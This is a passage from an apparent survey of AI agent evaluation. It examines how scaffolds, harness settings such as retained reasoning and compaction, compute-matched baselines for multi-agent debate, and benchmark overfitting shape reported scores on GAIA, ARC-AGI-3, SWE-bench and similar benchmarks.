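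The comparison between the planning scaffolds is cleaner because they had identical tools and differed only in prompts and control loop. Gemini scored 86.0% on the Level 2 questions with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a difference of about 11 points. The small gaps for GPT-5.5 are much weaker evidence that the scaffold matters. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, which can't be negative, so variation between runs would produce some gap even if all three scaffolds were the same program.

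Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less to stronger models. This was true within the Claude family at Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. He had also predicted that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct at Level 2, which it did for the Claude models but not clearly for Gemini or GPT-5.5. He expected planning first to help with questions about attached files, but it helped in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that benefit disappeared when he left out the broken attempts. This was a weak test because there were only 16 such questions. The registered prediction that succeeded was the most modest, that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1.

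The better scaffolds did not score higher by generating more text. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. ReAct also produced about 65% more output tokens than planner-then-executor. Starace could not compare the totals because providers count input tokens too differently.

### Specialists, generalists and leaderboards

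Developers can write a scaffold for a single benchmark. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they could compare a specialist scaffold with a generalist one that uses the same tools and prompts everywhere. The specialist won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time, so the SWE-bench result is stronger evidence of a specialist advantage.

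The generalist was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons, so some of the specialists' lead may be due to higher spending. But more computation did not reliably improve accuracy. When Kapoor and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort and kept the scaffold fixed, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 cases.

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a specialist scaffold, the official one, for a third benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, in which the agent handles requests from airline customers, but they threw out the results. The scaffold's prompt included worked examples, and some of these were tasks from the benchmark itself. The team found this only when they searched the logs after paying for the runs. In a fixed-model comparison, any gain from the leaked tasks would have looked like an effect of the scaffold's design.

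On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with one specialist scaffold, Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with another, SeeAct, which uses screenshots. The choice of scaffold would therefore have determined which company's models scored higher.

Gundlach and colleagues analysed data from the same leaderboard on 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist's accuracy at roughly a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in these cases would lower the price as much as two years of progress. They also tried to compare the importance of scaffolds and models by predicting scores from the benchmark and the price of the run, then adding the identity of either the model or the scaffold. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction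 more.

That last result depends heavily on which models and scaffolds are on the leaderboard. If the models are all fairly strong and the scaffolds range from excellent to poor, scaffolds will explain more of the variation than models do, and a different selection could reverse the order. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools than against the one they used, a generalist scaffold in which the model acts by writing Python code. They also note that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

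### Does a scaffold help every model equally?

If it did, we could measure a scaffold once and add its effect to any model's score. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested an additive model of this kind. They borrowed item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In their version, the chance of success is

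P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The two θ terms are the abilities of the model and the scaffold, and β is the difficulty of the task. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

Even in this simple model, the number of points a scaffold adds depends on the chance of success without it. A scaffold worth one unit of ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but it raises 10% only to 23% and 90% only to 96%. Some of the variation between studies could therefore come from how hard the tasks were for the language models.

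Ge and colleagues hid the results for some combinations of model and scaffold, and predicted them from other combinations that contained the same parts. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the additive model scored 0.923. A version fitted to all the data, including the hidden results, scored 0.935. A predictor that used only the average success rate on each task scored 0.839.

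This shows that treating scaffolds and models separately works well for forecasting, but it is less convincing as evidence that scaffolds help all models equally. Task difficulty alone gives a score of 0.839, and an additive model could rank most results correctly while being wrong about a few unusual pairings. The results also come from public leaderboards, where developers chose which models to run in which scaffolds. In Starace's regression on GAIA, which uses the same scale as this formula, scaffold effects differed strongly between models. Ge and colleagues warn that the additive pattern may not hold as companies train models together with specialised scaffolds.

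### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The most striking result for a single model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The games have no instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. An agent earns credit for each level it completes, based on how many actions it needed compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. The full results show that the two scores come from different reasoning settings.

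| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

At equal settings, the difference is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

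Both harnesses give the same games to the same model, but they differ in which parts of the model's history they keep. The Standard harness returns earlier observations and the model's visible replies, but not its private reasoning. It prompts the model to write down anything it may need later, and drops the oldest part of the record when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. It also summarises a long history (called compaction) instead of cutting it off.

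OpenAI had argued for these two features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and generated about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI found that the model had been working out each game afresh after every action because it could see its past moves but not the plans behind them. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the same two settings because it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex.

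ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide what to keep in its notes. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its own developer built for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet had responded to the July post in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he can accept if the settings and costs are reported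 clearly.

Extra compute can't explain the gap, since the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses. If we follow OpenAI, the natural reading is elicitation, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and preserves the model's own work. But if deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested, as ARC Prize intends, the adapter does some of the test for the model. The last section described the same kind of dispute over analogies and the code interpreter.

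The two scores also don't show whether Astra would sometimes complete the remaining games in the Standard harness if it had many attempts, or which of the adapter's changes mattered. Without reasoning, Astra's score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra has no private reasoning at that setting, there is none to preserve, so compaction or some other difference would have to explain the rise. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it does more of its thinking in the visible replies, which that harness keeps.

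### Changing one part at a time

In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to split the gap between the two harnesses into parts by testing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games. He started from the Standard harness and changed one feature at each step.

| Configuration | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drop old turns, invite notes | 9.2 |
| Summarise old turns, invite notes | 63.1 |
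| Summarise old turns, no invitation | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: also replay the model's reasoning | 71.8 |

Replacing deletion with summaries closed 86% of the gap without returning any private reasoning. Removing the invitation to make notes lowered the score by 27 points, and replaying the reasoning then raised it by 36. The value of replay probably depends on whether the model is also taking notes, but no run combined the two.

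These numbers are fragile, as Lencevicius acknowledges. Each mean counts only one run per game, and two runs of one game in the same Standard configuration scored 58 and 18. For another configuration, he replaced a run that had scored 71 with one that scored 18, after a change to the summary settings. This replacement alone raised the share he attributes to replay from 35% to 57%. He also chose games on which the two harnesses were known to differ widely. Still, the result makes it doubtful that retained reasoning explains the whole gap, at least for this model.

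In a larger experiment in the same paper, losing context lowered scores only when the model could not recover the fact it needed. Lencevicius built short artificial tasks in which the model sees a fact early on and later needs it to choose among ten options. With the full history, a small OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the scaffold deleted the early history and the fact was not available elsewhere, the model was right in 15 of 200, close to chance. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right every time. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern, except that it declined to choose when the fact was unavailable.

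### Why the results differ so much

This experiment suggests one reason ARC-AGI-3 is so sensitive to the scaffold. Its games require an agent to work out rules over many moves, and no file contains those rules. A coding agent that forgets part of a program can usually open the file again. Rereading uses more tokens, but the agent often still completes the task. This may partly explain why METR found so little difference between scaffolds on software-heavy tasks, though nobody has tested that directly.

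The choice of baseline matters at least as much. METR compared the vendor scaffolds with general ones that already suited the models. By contrast, ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness deliberately minimal, and OpenCode barely worked with GPT-5.1 Codex Max. A large gain over a weak or badly matched scaffold may only show that the scaffold held the model back, as AutoGPT did with GPT-4 in METR's 2024 study.

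Sometimes a trivial submission error lowers scores. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting them, so the grader received an empty patch. Adding one check before submission could raise the pass rate by more than 2%. An agent whose scaffold already handled submission correctly would gain nothing.

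Models are also trained to work in different ways. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this may help explain the pair's very high scores on CORE-Bench. They have no direct evidence, and METR found no such advantage when it tested Opus 4.5 on its own tasks. If companies do develop models and scaffolds together, scaffolds built by others may start to look worse for reasons unrelated to their design.

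METR gave both scaffolds the same number of tokens, but the specialist scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard usually spent more than the generalist one. The next section covers comparisons at equal compute.

Pooling results from several scaffolds can also hide a difference in budget. If researchers count the tasks that at least one of five scaffolds solves, a high total isn't enough to show that the scaffolds have different strengths, because five runs of the same scaffold would also solve more tasks than one run. Suppose that on a benchmark of 500 tasks, a system always solves 100, never solves 200, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the other 200. One run will solve about 140 tasks, and five runs will together solve about 234. To show that five scaffolds have different strengths, researchers would need to compare their combined total with that of five runs of the best one.

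## How much of a gain does a plain baseline reach with the same compute?

A single scaffold that calls its model many times also needs a baseline with similar compute, just as five pooled scaffolds need to be compared with five runs of one scaffold. Triframe, for example, collects several proposals and several ratings before each action. If it beats a loop that makes one call per action, the reason may be its design or just the extra calls. To tell which, we have to give the simple loop about as much compute, as the invented example did with its vote over five attempts.

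Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent systems, scaffolds in which several models, or several copies of one model, exchange messages. In a common design called debate, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and answers again. A debate between K agents over T rounds uses K × T model calls, but papers often compare it with a single answer from one agent.

### Rules for a fair comparison

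Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a single-author preprint, proposes a way to do the accounting. The evaluator records six resources for each system:

- thinking tokens, which the model spends on reasoning before it answers
- total tokens, including everything the agents read
- money
- time
- the number of independent attempts
- calls to outside tools and checkers, such as a search engine or unit tests

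Two different designs can rarely be equal on all six resources, so the evaluator has to declare which ones to match before seeing any results. The preprint also sorts baselines into four categories.

| Category | Baseline | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | One answer from one agent | Whether the whole system scores higher, but not why |
| B | Several independent answers and a vote, with no check that costs are equal | Whether communication adds anything to repeated sampling |
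| C | A baseline under the same limit on a stated resource | Which system does better under that limit |
| D | A baseline measured at many budgets | Which system does better at the new system's own cost |

A comparison can be informative even if the agents and the baseline don't use exactly equal amounts of the matched resources. If the baseline uses no more than the agents and does at least as well, coordination between the agents has brought no gain over it. If the baseline uses less and does worse, we can't tell whether coordination helped, because the baseline might have caught up with a larger budget. The result supports a gain only if the agents beat a baseline that used at least as much, and it doesn't show a gain over other baselines.

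A 2025 experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li shows the rule at work. They ran debates with five agents and also took a majority vote over the agents' first answers, before any agent had read another's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged their results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, the vote 74.7% and the full debate 71.5%. Compared with a single answer, the debate seems to gain 4.5 points. But the vote is the debate's own first round, so it must cost less, and it scored about 3 points higher. On average, the agents would have done better to vote and stop. (The debate did beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations. Those cases remain undecided, because the debate also spent more.)

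The preprint splits such a gain into two parts:

p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_G].

Here p_A is the accuracy of the multi-agent system, p_G is the accuracy of a single answer, and f(B) is the best accuracy that any design without communication could reach within the system's budget B. The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of extra compute. If we use the vote's accuracy as an estimate of f(B), the debate's 4.5-point gain is the sum of roughly +7.6 points from compute and −3.1 points from coordination.

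The equation holds for any value of f(B), so it can't show what caused the gain. The true f(B) is also unknown. A real baseline within the budget gives only a lower limit for it, so −3.1 is an upper limit for the effect of coordination. A better use of the same tokens, such as a vote over more answers, could make the debate look worse.

How many answers would that be? Suppose the prompt has c tokens and each answer has ℓ, so that one sample costs c + ℓ. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the other agents gave in the round before. The debate costs KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens in total. Dividing by the cost of one sample gives

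k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

Suppose five agents debate for two rounds, with prompts and answers of 500 tokens each, so that r = 0.5. The prompts and answers for the ten calls use 10,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, which adds another 10,000. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 20 single samples, and a baseline that votes over five answers uses a quarter as many.

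When the prompt is long and the answers are short, say r = 0.1, the same debate uses only as much compute as 12 samples. If the agents reread the answers from all earlier rounds, including their own, compute grows with the square of the number of rounds. At r = 0.5, a third round then brings the total to 52.5 samples, compared with 35 if the agents read only the latest answers from the others.

### What happens to published gains

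Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these categories to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies report both a single answer and a sampled baseline, giving 318 paired comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in only 123 of them, and in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 wins over the single answer were large enough to distinguish from sampling noise. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than sampled or matched baselines.

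We can't infer from this how often coordination helps across the literature, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, and one of them supplies 180 of the configurations. The average deficit was much smaller against baselines with a matched resource (1.2 points) than against sampled baselines in general (5.1 points), although the matched figure comes from only two studies.

One of those two comes from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), which gave single agents and several multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens. The models had no tools and answered questions that require a chain of facts. A single agent could spend the whole budget in one call. In the sequential design, a planner divided the question into steps, a series of workers split the budget, and an aggregator wrote the answer. In the debate, two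 agents answered the question and criticised each other. In the ensemble, several workers answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
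| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, the debate leads the single agent by 8 points. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because no system produces useful reasoning on so small a budget. The way tokens are counted may also contribute to the lead. Prompts and final answers don't count as thinking tokens, so the debate could still do some of its reasoning in its messages.

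With 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the best average, but its lead over the debate shrinks to less than a point. The ensemble shows that repeated sampling can be a weak baseline when each sample gets too few tokens. It did far worse than one agent with 1,000 tokens when its workers had to split that budget, but nearly caught up when each worker had enough.

The token limits were maximums, and the systems did not use them equally. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed an average of 217 to 286 tokens of reasoning as a single agent, depending on which of the systems answered correctly, and about twice as many in the sequential design. These counts are uncertain because Google's interface reveals the true amount only approximately. If the single agent did use less, its wins are still valid under the directional rule, but a multi-agent win would be weak evidence. On the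 harder question set, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3 to 5 points higher in the debate than alone at every limit from 500 tokens up. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering removed much of that lead at most limits and all of it at 2,000 tokens.

The two designs also failed on different questions, which an average difference in accuracy doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single agent and 72 only in the sequential design. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the right one and sometimes led it away from the question.

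### The argument from information

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason why one agent should do at least as well as several. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass on. The agents write M using only C, so M can't contain any information about Y that C lacks. In symbols,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. It follows that an ideal reader of C makes no more mistakes than an ideal reader of M, because the first reader could always write the messages and then decide as the second would.

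But language models don't use all the information in what they read. They do better on a maths problem after writing a worked solution, even though the solution contains no information about the answer that the problem didn't already contain. Messages between agents could help in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related result for agents that all see the same evidence, and points out that it does not rank debate and voting at equal compute. Both are ways to use compute, so only an experiment can show which works better.

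The inequality also assumes that the single agent makes full use of everything it sees. Tran and Kiela tested this assumption by corrupting the text given to one model, Qwen3-30B. The single agent did better than the sequential design when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but worse at 70%. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent did better even at the heaviest level. Splitting up the work may therefore help when the input is misleading, but they tested only one model and one multi-agent design.

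Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents with shared evidence, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got about 58% right with 14,000 tokens per question. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate.

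He then replaced the messages between the agents with messages about other questions. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to 55.0%, so the content of the discussion can't have contributed much. The debates may even have spread mistakes, since they ended with every agent agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, while five independent answers all agreed on a wrong answer for 2.4%.

### When coordination helps

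When agents have different evidence, communication can give them more information than any single agent had. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five see four criteria that favour a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, while a vote over 30 answers from agents with the same partial views was right 1.0% of the time with nearly the same compute. In a matched-compute comparison, this looks like a large gain from coordination.

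The result is still poor. Random guessing would get 25%, and a debate with irrelevant messages got 24.8%. A single call that saw all the evidence got 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens. The voting agents did so badly because the evidence they shared pointed to the wrong candidate, and any disturbance would have moved them closer to chance. Matching compute doesn't make a comparison useful if the baseline is bound to fail. An evaluator should also try giving one agent all the evidence, if it fits into a single prompt.

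In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four multi-agent designs on six tool-use benchmarks, with the same prompts, tools and compute budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the ones before, every multi-agent design scored lower than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Financial analysis divides more easily into parts that agents can work on separately. When a team splits a fixed budget, each agent has fewer tokens for a long chain of steps and uses some of them on messages to other agents. The same overhead also hurt the teams' performance on tasks with many tools.

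Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once the single agent already solved more than about 45% of tasks. The version they later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of further configurations on two programming benchmarks. They call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

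The caution seems right. Strong baselines have less room to improve, and noise can produce a similar pattern, because an unlucky run by the single agent lowers its score and makes the team look better by comparison. The matching was also loose by the standards of PACE, which classifies it as a shared cap on the number of iterations.

A follow-up, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), tested the threshold on agents that serve users under a written policy. With the same model playing the user throughout, the single agent was the better choice at every ability level measured and cost far less. The proposed explanation is that users reveal what they want one message at a time, so a coordinator can't divide the work in advance. But only two test conditions were clearly below 45%, and replacing the model that played the user turned one tie into a 10-point gain for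 the multi-agent system.

### A score for every budget

In Tran and Kiela's table, debate scores higher than the single agent with a budget of 100 tokens, lower with 1,000, and almost the same with 10,000. A single row isn't enough to judge which design is better. Evaluators can plot the score against the budget instead of choosing one row.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute did this on a larger scale in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran recent models in one simple ReAct scaffold with between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt. The scaffold summarised long histories, and the model could submit any number of answers. The curve shows the average score reached after each token budget t, which on most benchmarks is the share of attempts that have succeeded by then.

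| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

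The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks vary widely between models. Still, a team could add a planner to this scaffold on Humanity's Last Exam, let it run to 5 million tokens, and report a gain of 12 points over the usual protocol even if the planner contributed nothing. This would be much less likely on SWE-Bench Pro. But a small gain there doesn't show that the models have reached their limit, because the budgets were already large and a different scaffold might make better use of more tokens.

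Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, and they solved harder tasks. A budget that was large enough for one generation may therefore be too small for the next. If a baseline's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that score is only a lower limit on what the baseline can do.

A baseline's score also depends on how it divides its compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. At the full budget, ten short attempts raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. On TerminalBench, splitting the budget helped only at totals above 5 to 10 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.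 A fair test should therefore include both a long run and several shorter ones. The evaluator should use separate tasks to choose between them, because picking the better one on the test tasks would give the baseline an unfair advantage.

### Which resource should be equal?

For the debate with five agents and two rounds, "the same compute" could mean several things. The baseline gets five samples if we match the number of independent first answers, ten if we match the number of calls, and 20 if we match total tokens and r is 0.5. Matching time might allow hundreds, since independent samples can run in parallel while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first.

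Each measure of compute favours some designs. Counting only thinking tokens leaves out the compute used for reading, which is large when agents exchange long messages. Counting total tokens includes repeated history in full. Monetary cost reflects the discount for cached text, but it changes whenever a provider changes its prices. Counting model calls gives a one-word verdict the same weight as a long proof. None of these measures includes the work done inside a tool.

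Money or waiting time is usually the natural measure for a customer. A researcher who wants to know whether communication itself helps should probably match total tokens and give both systems the same tools, because a difference in tools can outweigh all the others. In one comparison in the PACE audit, the multi-agent system scored 96.5% and the baseline 57.0%, but they did not have the same tools. The choice of measure matters less if a scaffold's advantage holds under several of them, but if it holds under only one, the evaluator should have good reasons for using that measure and should have declared it in advance.

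### May hidden tests choose the answer?

Voting works for short answers, but correct computer programs are rarely identical, so a baseline that writes programs needs another way to choose among its attempts. The selection method can affect the baseline's score more than the extra attempts do.

Wang and colleagues ran three models five times on each of 89 command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded about 68% of the time. When each model judged its own five attempts and picked one, the average success rate rose to 72.3%. When the benchmark's hidden unit tests were used to pick the attempt, it rose to 82.0%, which is the share of tasks where at least one of five attempts succeeded (pass@5). Without the tests, the gain was therefore about 4 points instead of 14.

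Feedback during an attempt also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. Even the 9.3-point gain depends on the answer key, because they counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission gave lower results on most benchmarks.

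A baseline can reasonably use hidden tests if the new scaffold used them too. If a team improved its scaffold by looking at test results on the same tasks, a baseline without those results had less information, so the comparison is unfair to it. Tests are also realistic when the real task supplies them, as when a programmer already has a test suite or a hacker can see whether a break-in worked. But if the aim is to predict what a customer will get on an open question, neither system should have them. It is safest to report results both with and without the tests, as Wang and colleagues did.

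For tasks without tests, a model can read all the attempts and choose or combine them. PACE's definition already counts this as communication, since one call reads the output of others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this method as the baseline for multi-agent systems that write free-form text. A scaffold with several rounds of discussion would then have to beat one in which a single call reads the attempts at the end.

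### How should the cost of design be spread?

All these comparisons leave out the compute used to develop the scaffold. Repeated sampling uses extra compute on every task, while a better scaffold may take a lot of compute to develop but add little on each task afterwards. Which uses less in total depends on the number of tasks.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on automatically rewritten scaffolds, the search ran 89 tasks once in each of five rounds, for a total of 445 runs. The finished scaffold then needs one run per new task, while the baseline keeps the original scaffold and makes five. If every run uses the same compute, the finished scaffold saves four runs per task, which offsets the search after about 111 new tasks (445 ÷ 4). On 89 new tasks, the search and the final runs would take 534 runs in total, compared with 445 for the baseline. A later section looks at whether such scaffolds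 beat the baseline.

This leaves out the model that designs the scaffold. In these experiments, a debugging agent read the records of the runs and wrote a report on every task, and a designer agent, which could take up to 500 turns, then rewrote the scaffold. More generally, the break-even number of tasks is

N = (S + D) / (b − s),

where S is the number of search runs, D is the cost of the debugger and designer, b is the baseline's cost per task, and s is the new scaffold's cost per task, all measured in ordinary runs. If the debugger and designer cost as much as the 445 search runs, the break-even point doubles to about 223 tasks. If they cost nothing but each run of the new scaffold uses twice as many tokens, it is about 148. If the new scaffold costs as much per task as five ordinary runs, the search never pays for itself. In the other direction, a judge that reads the baseline's five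 attempts makes the baseline more expensive and brings the break-even point closer.

A company that will run the scaffold on a million tasks can ignore the compute used to design it. But when a team builds a scaffold to report one score on one benchmark, the search for a design may use most of the compute behind the result, and leaving it out makes the scaffold appear to need far less compute than it did. Designing a scaffold by hand also takes work that papers seldom report, including engineers' time and abandoned versions.

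Abandoned versions also affect the score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 agent designs, none of which had a real advantage. Evaluations that ignored the search wrongly found an advantage 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for those that accounted for it. A baseline with equal compute on each task would not have revealed the mistake.

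## How does a scaffold overfit a benchmark, and which tests reveal it?

In the simulation at the end of the last section, the best of 20 equal designs looked good through luck alone. A developer can also overfit a scaffold more directly, by building in knowledge of particular tasks, such as an answer or the address of the right web page. Or they can build in strategies that suit one benchmark's kind of task and help nowhere else. A test that exposes memorised answers may miss both lucky results and these narrow strategies.

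### Knowledge of particular tasks

Agent benchmarks are easy to overfit because they are small. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by Kapoor and colleagues, points out that they typically have a few hundred tasks, so a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100% on many of them. A scaffold can contain such a table, whereas a language model trained on a test question may or may not reproduce the answer.

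The paper's main example is STeP, which then led the leaderboard of the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. WebArena has 812 tasks, mostly on copies of six websites, including Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. STeP solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next-best agent, with the help of routines hand-written for the benchmark's tasks. For example, several tasks involve visiting a Reddit user's profile, so one routine adds "/user/" and the username to the site's address. That routine would fail if the site changed its address format, and none of the routines would help on a website that STeP's developers had never seen.

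With its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize released an extreme example of overfitting, a scaffold that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. ARC Prize therefore excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard. It can't ensure that developers ignore the public games while they work, and those games are also easier than the private ones.

### Strategies for one kind of task

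ARC Prize calls the use of known games task-specific overfitting. It calls preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general domain-specific overfitting, whether by training a model on many lookalike games or by writing advice about such games into the scaffold. Even the choice of tools can bring in a designer's knowledge. Such a system might do well on unseen private games, so a held-out set of similar games would not reveal the problem. ARC Prize objects because the score would partly measure how much human intelligence went into the design.

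To test how well such scaffolds generalize, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games. It then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. The results varied widely. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one. On BP35, it scored 0.0% either way.

These two examples fit poorly with ARC Prize's conclusion that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones, because neither game is among the three that the researchers worked with. The 97.1% result looks like successful transfer to one new game, while the BP35 result looks like complete failure on another. It is safer to conclude that a large gain on a few games does little to predict performance on the next one.

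At launch in March 2026, the official leaderboard limited the scaffold to a short fixed prompt and a rule that carried the model's last reply forward. ARC Prize has since moved to the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses described earlier, neither of which contains strategies for the games.

Keeping the test tasks private was not enough for the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt neither explained which number stood for which colour nor named the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses such cases as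 "knowledge-dependent overfitting". This overfitting occurs in a model's weights, but a scaffold designer can exploit the same similarity between public and private tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore made 110 private games whose rules overlap little with those of the public games.

### The best of 20 equal scaffolds

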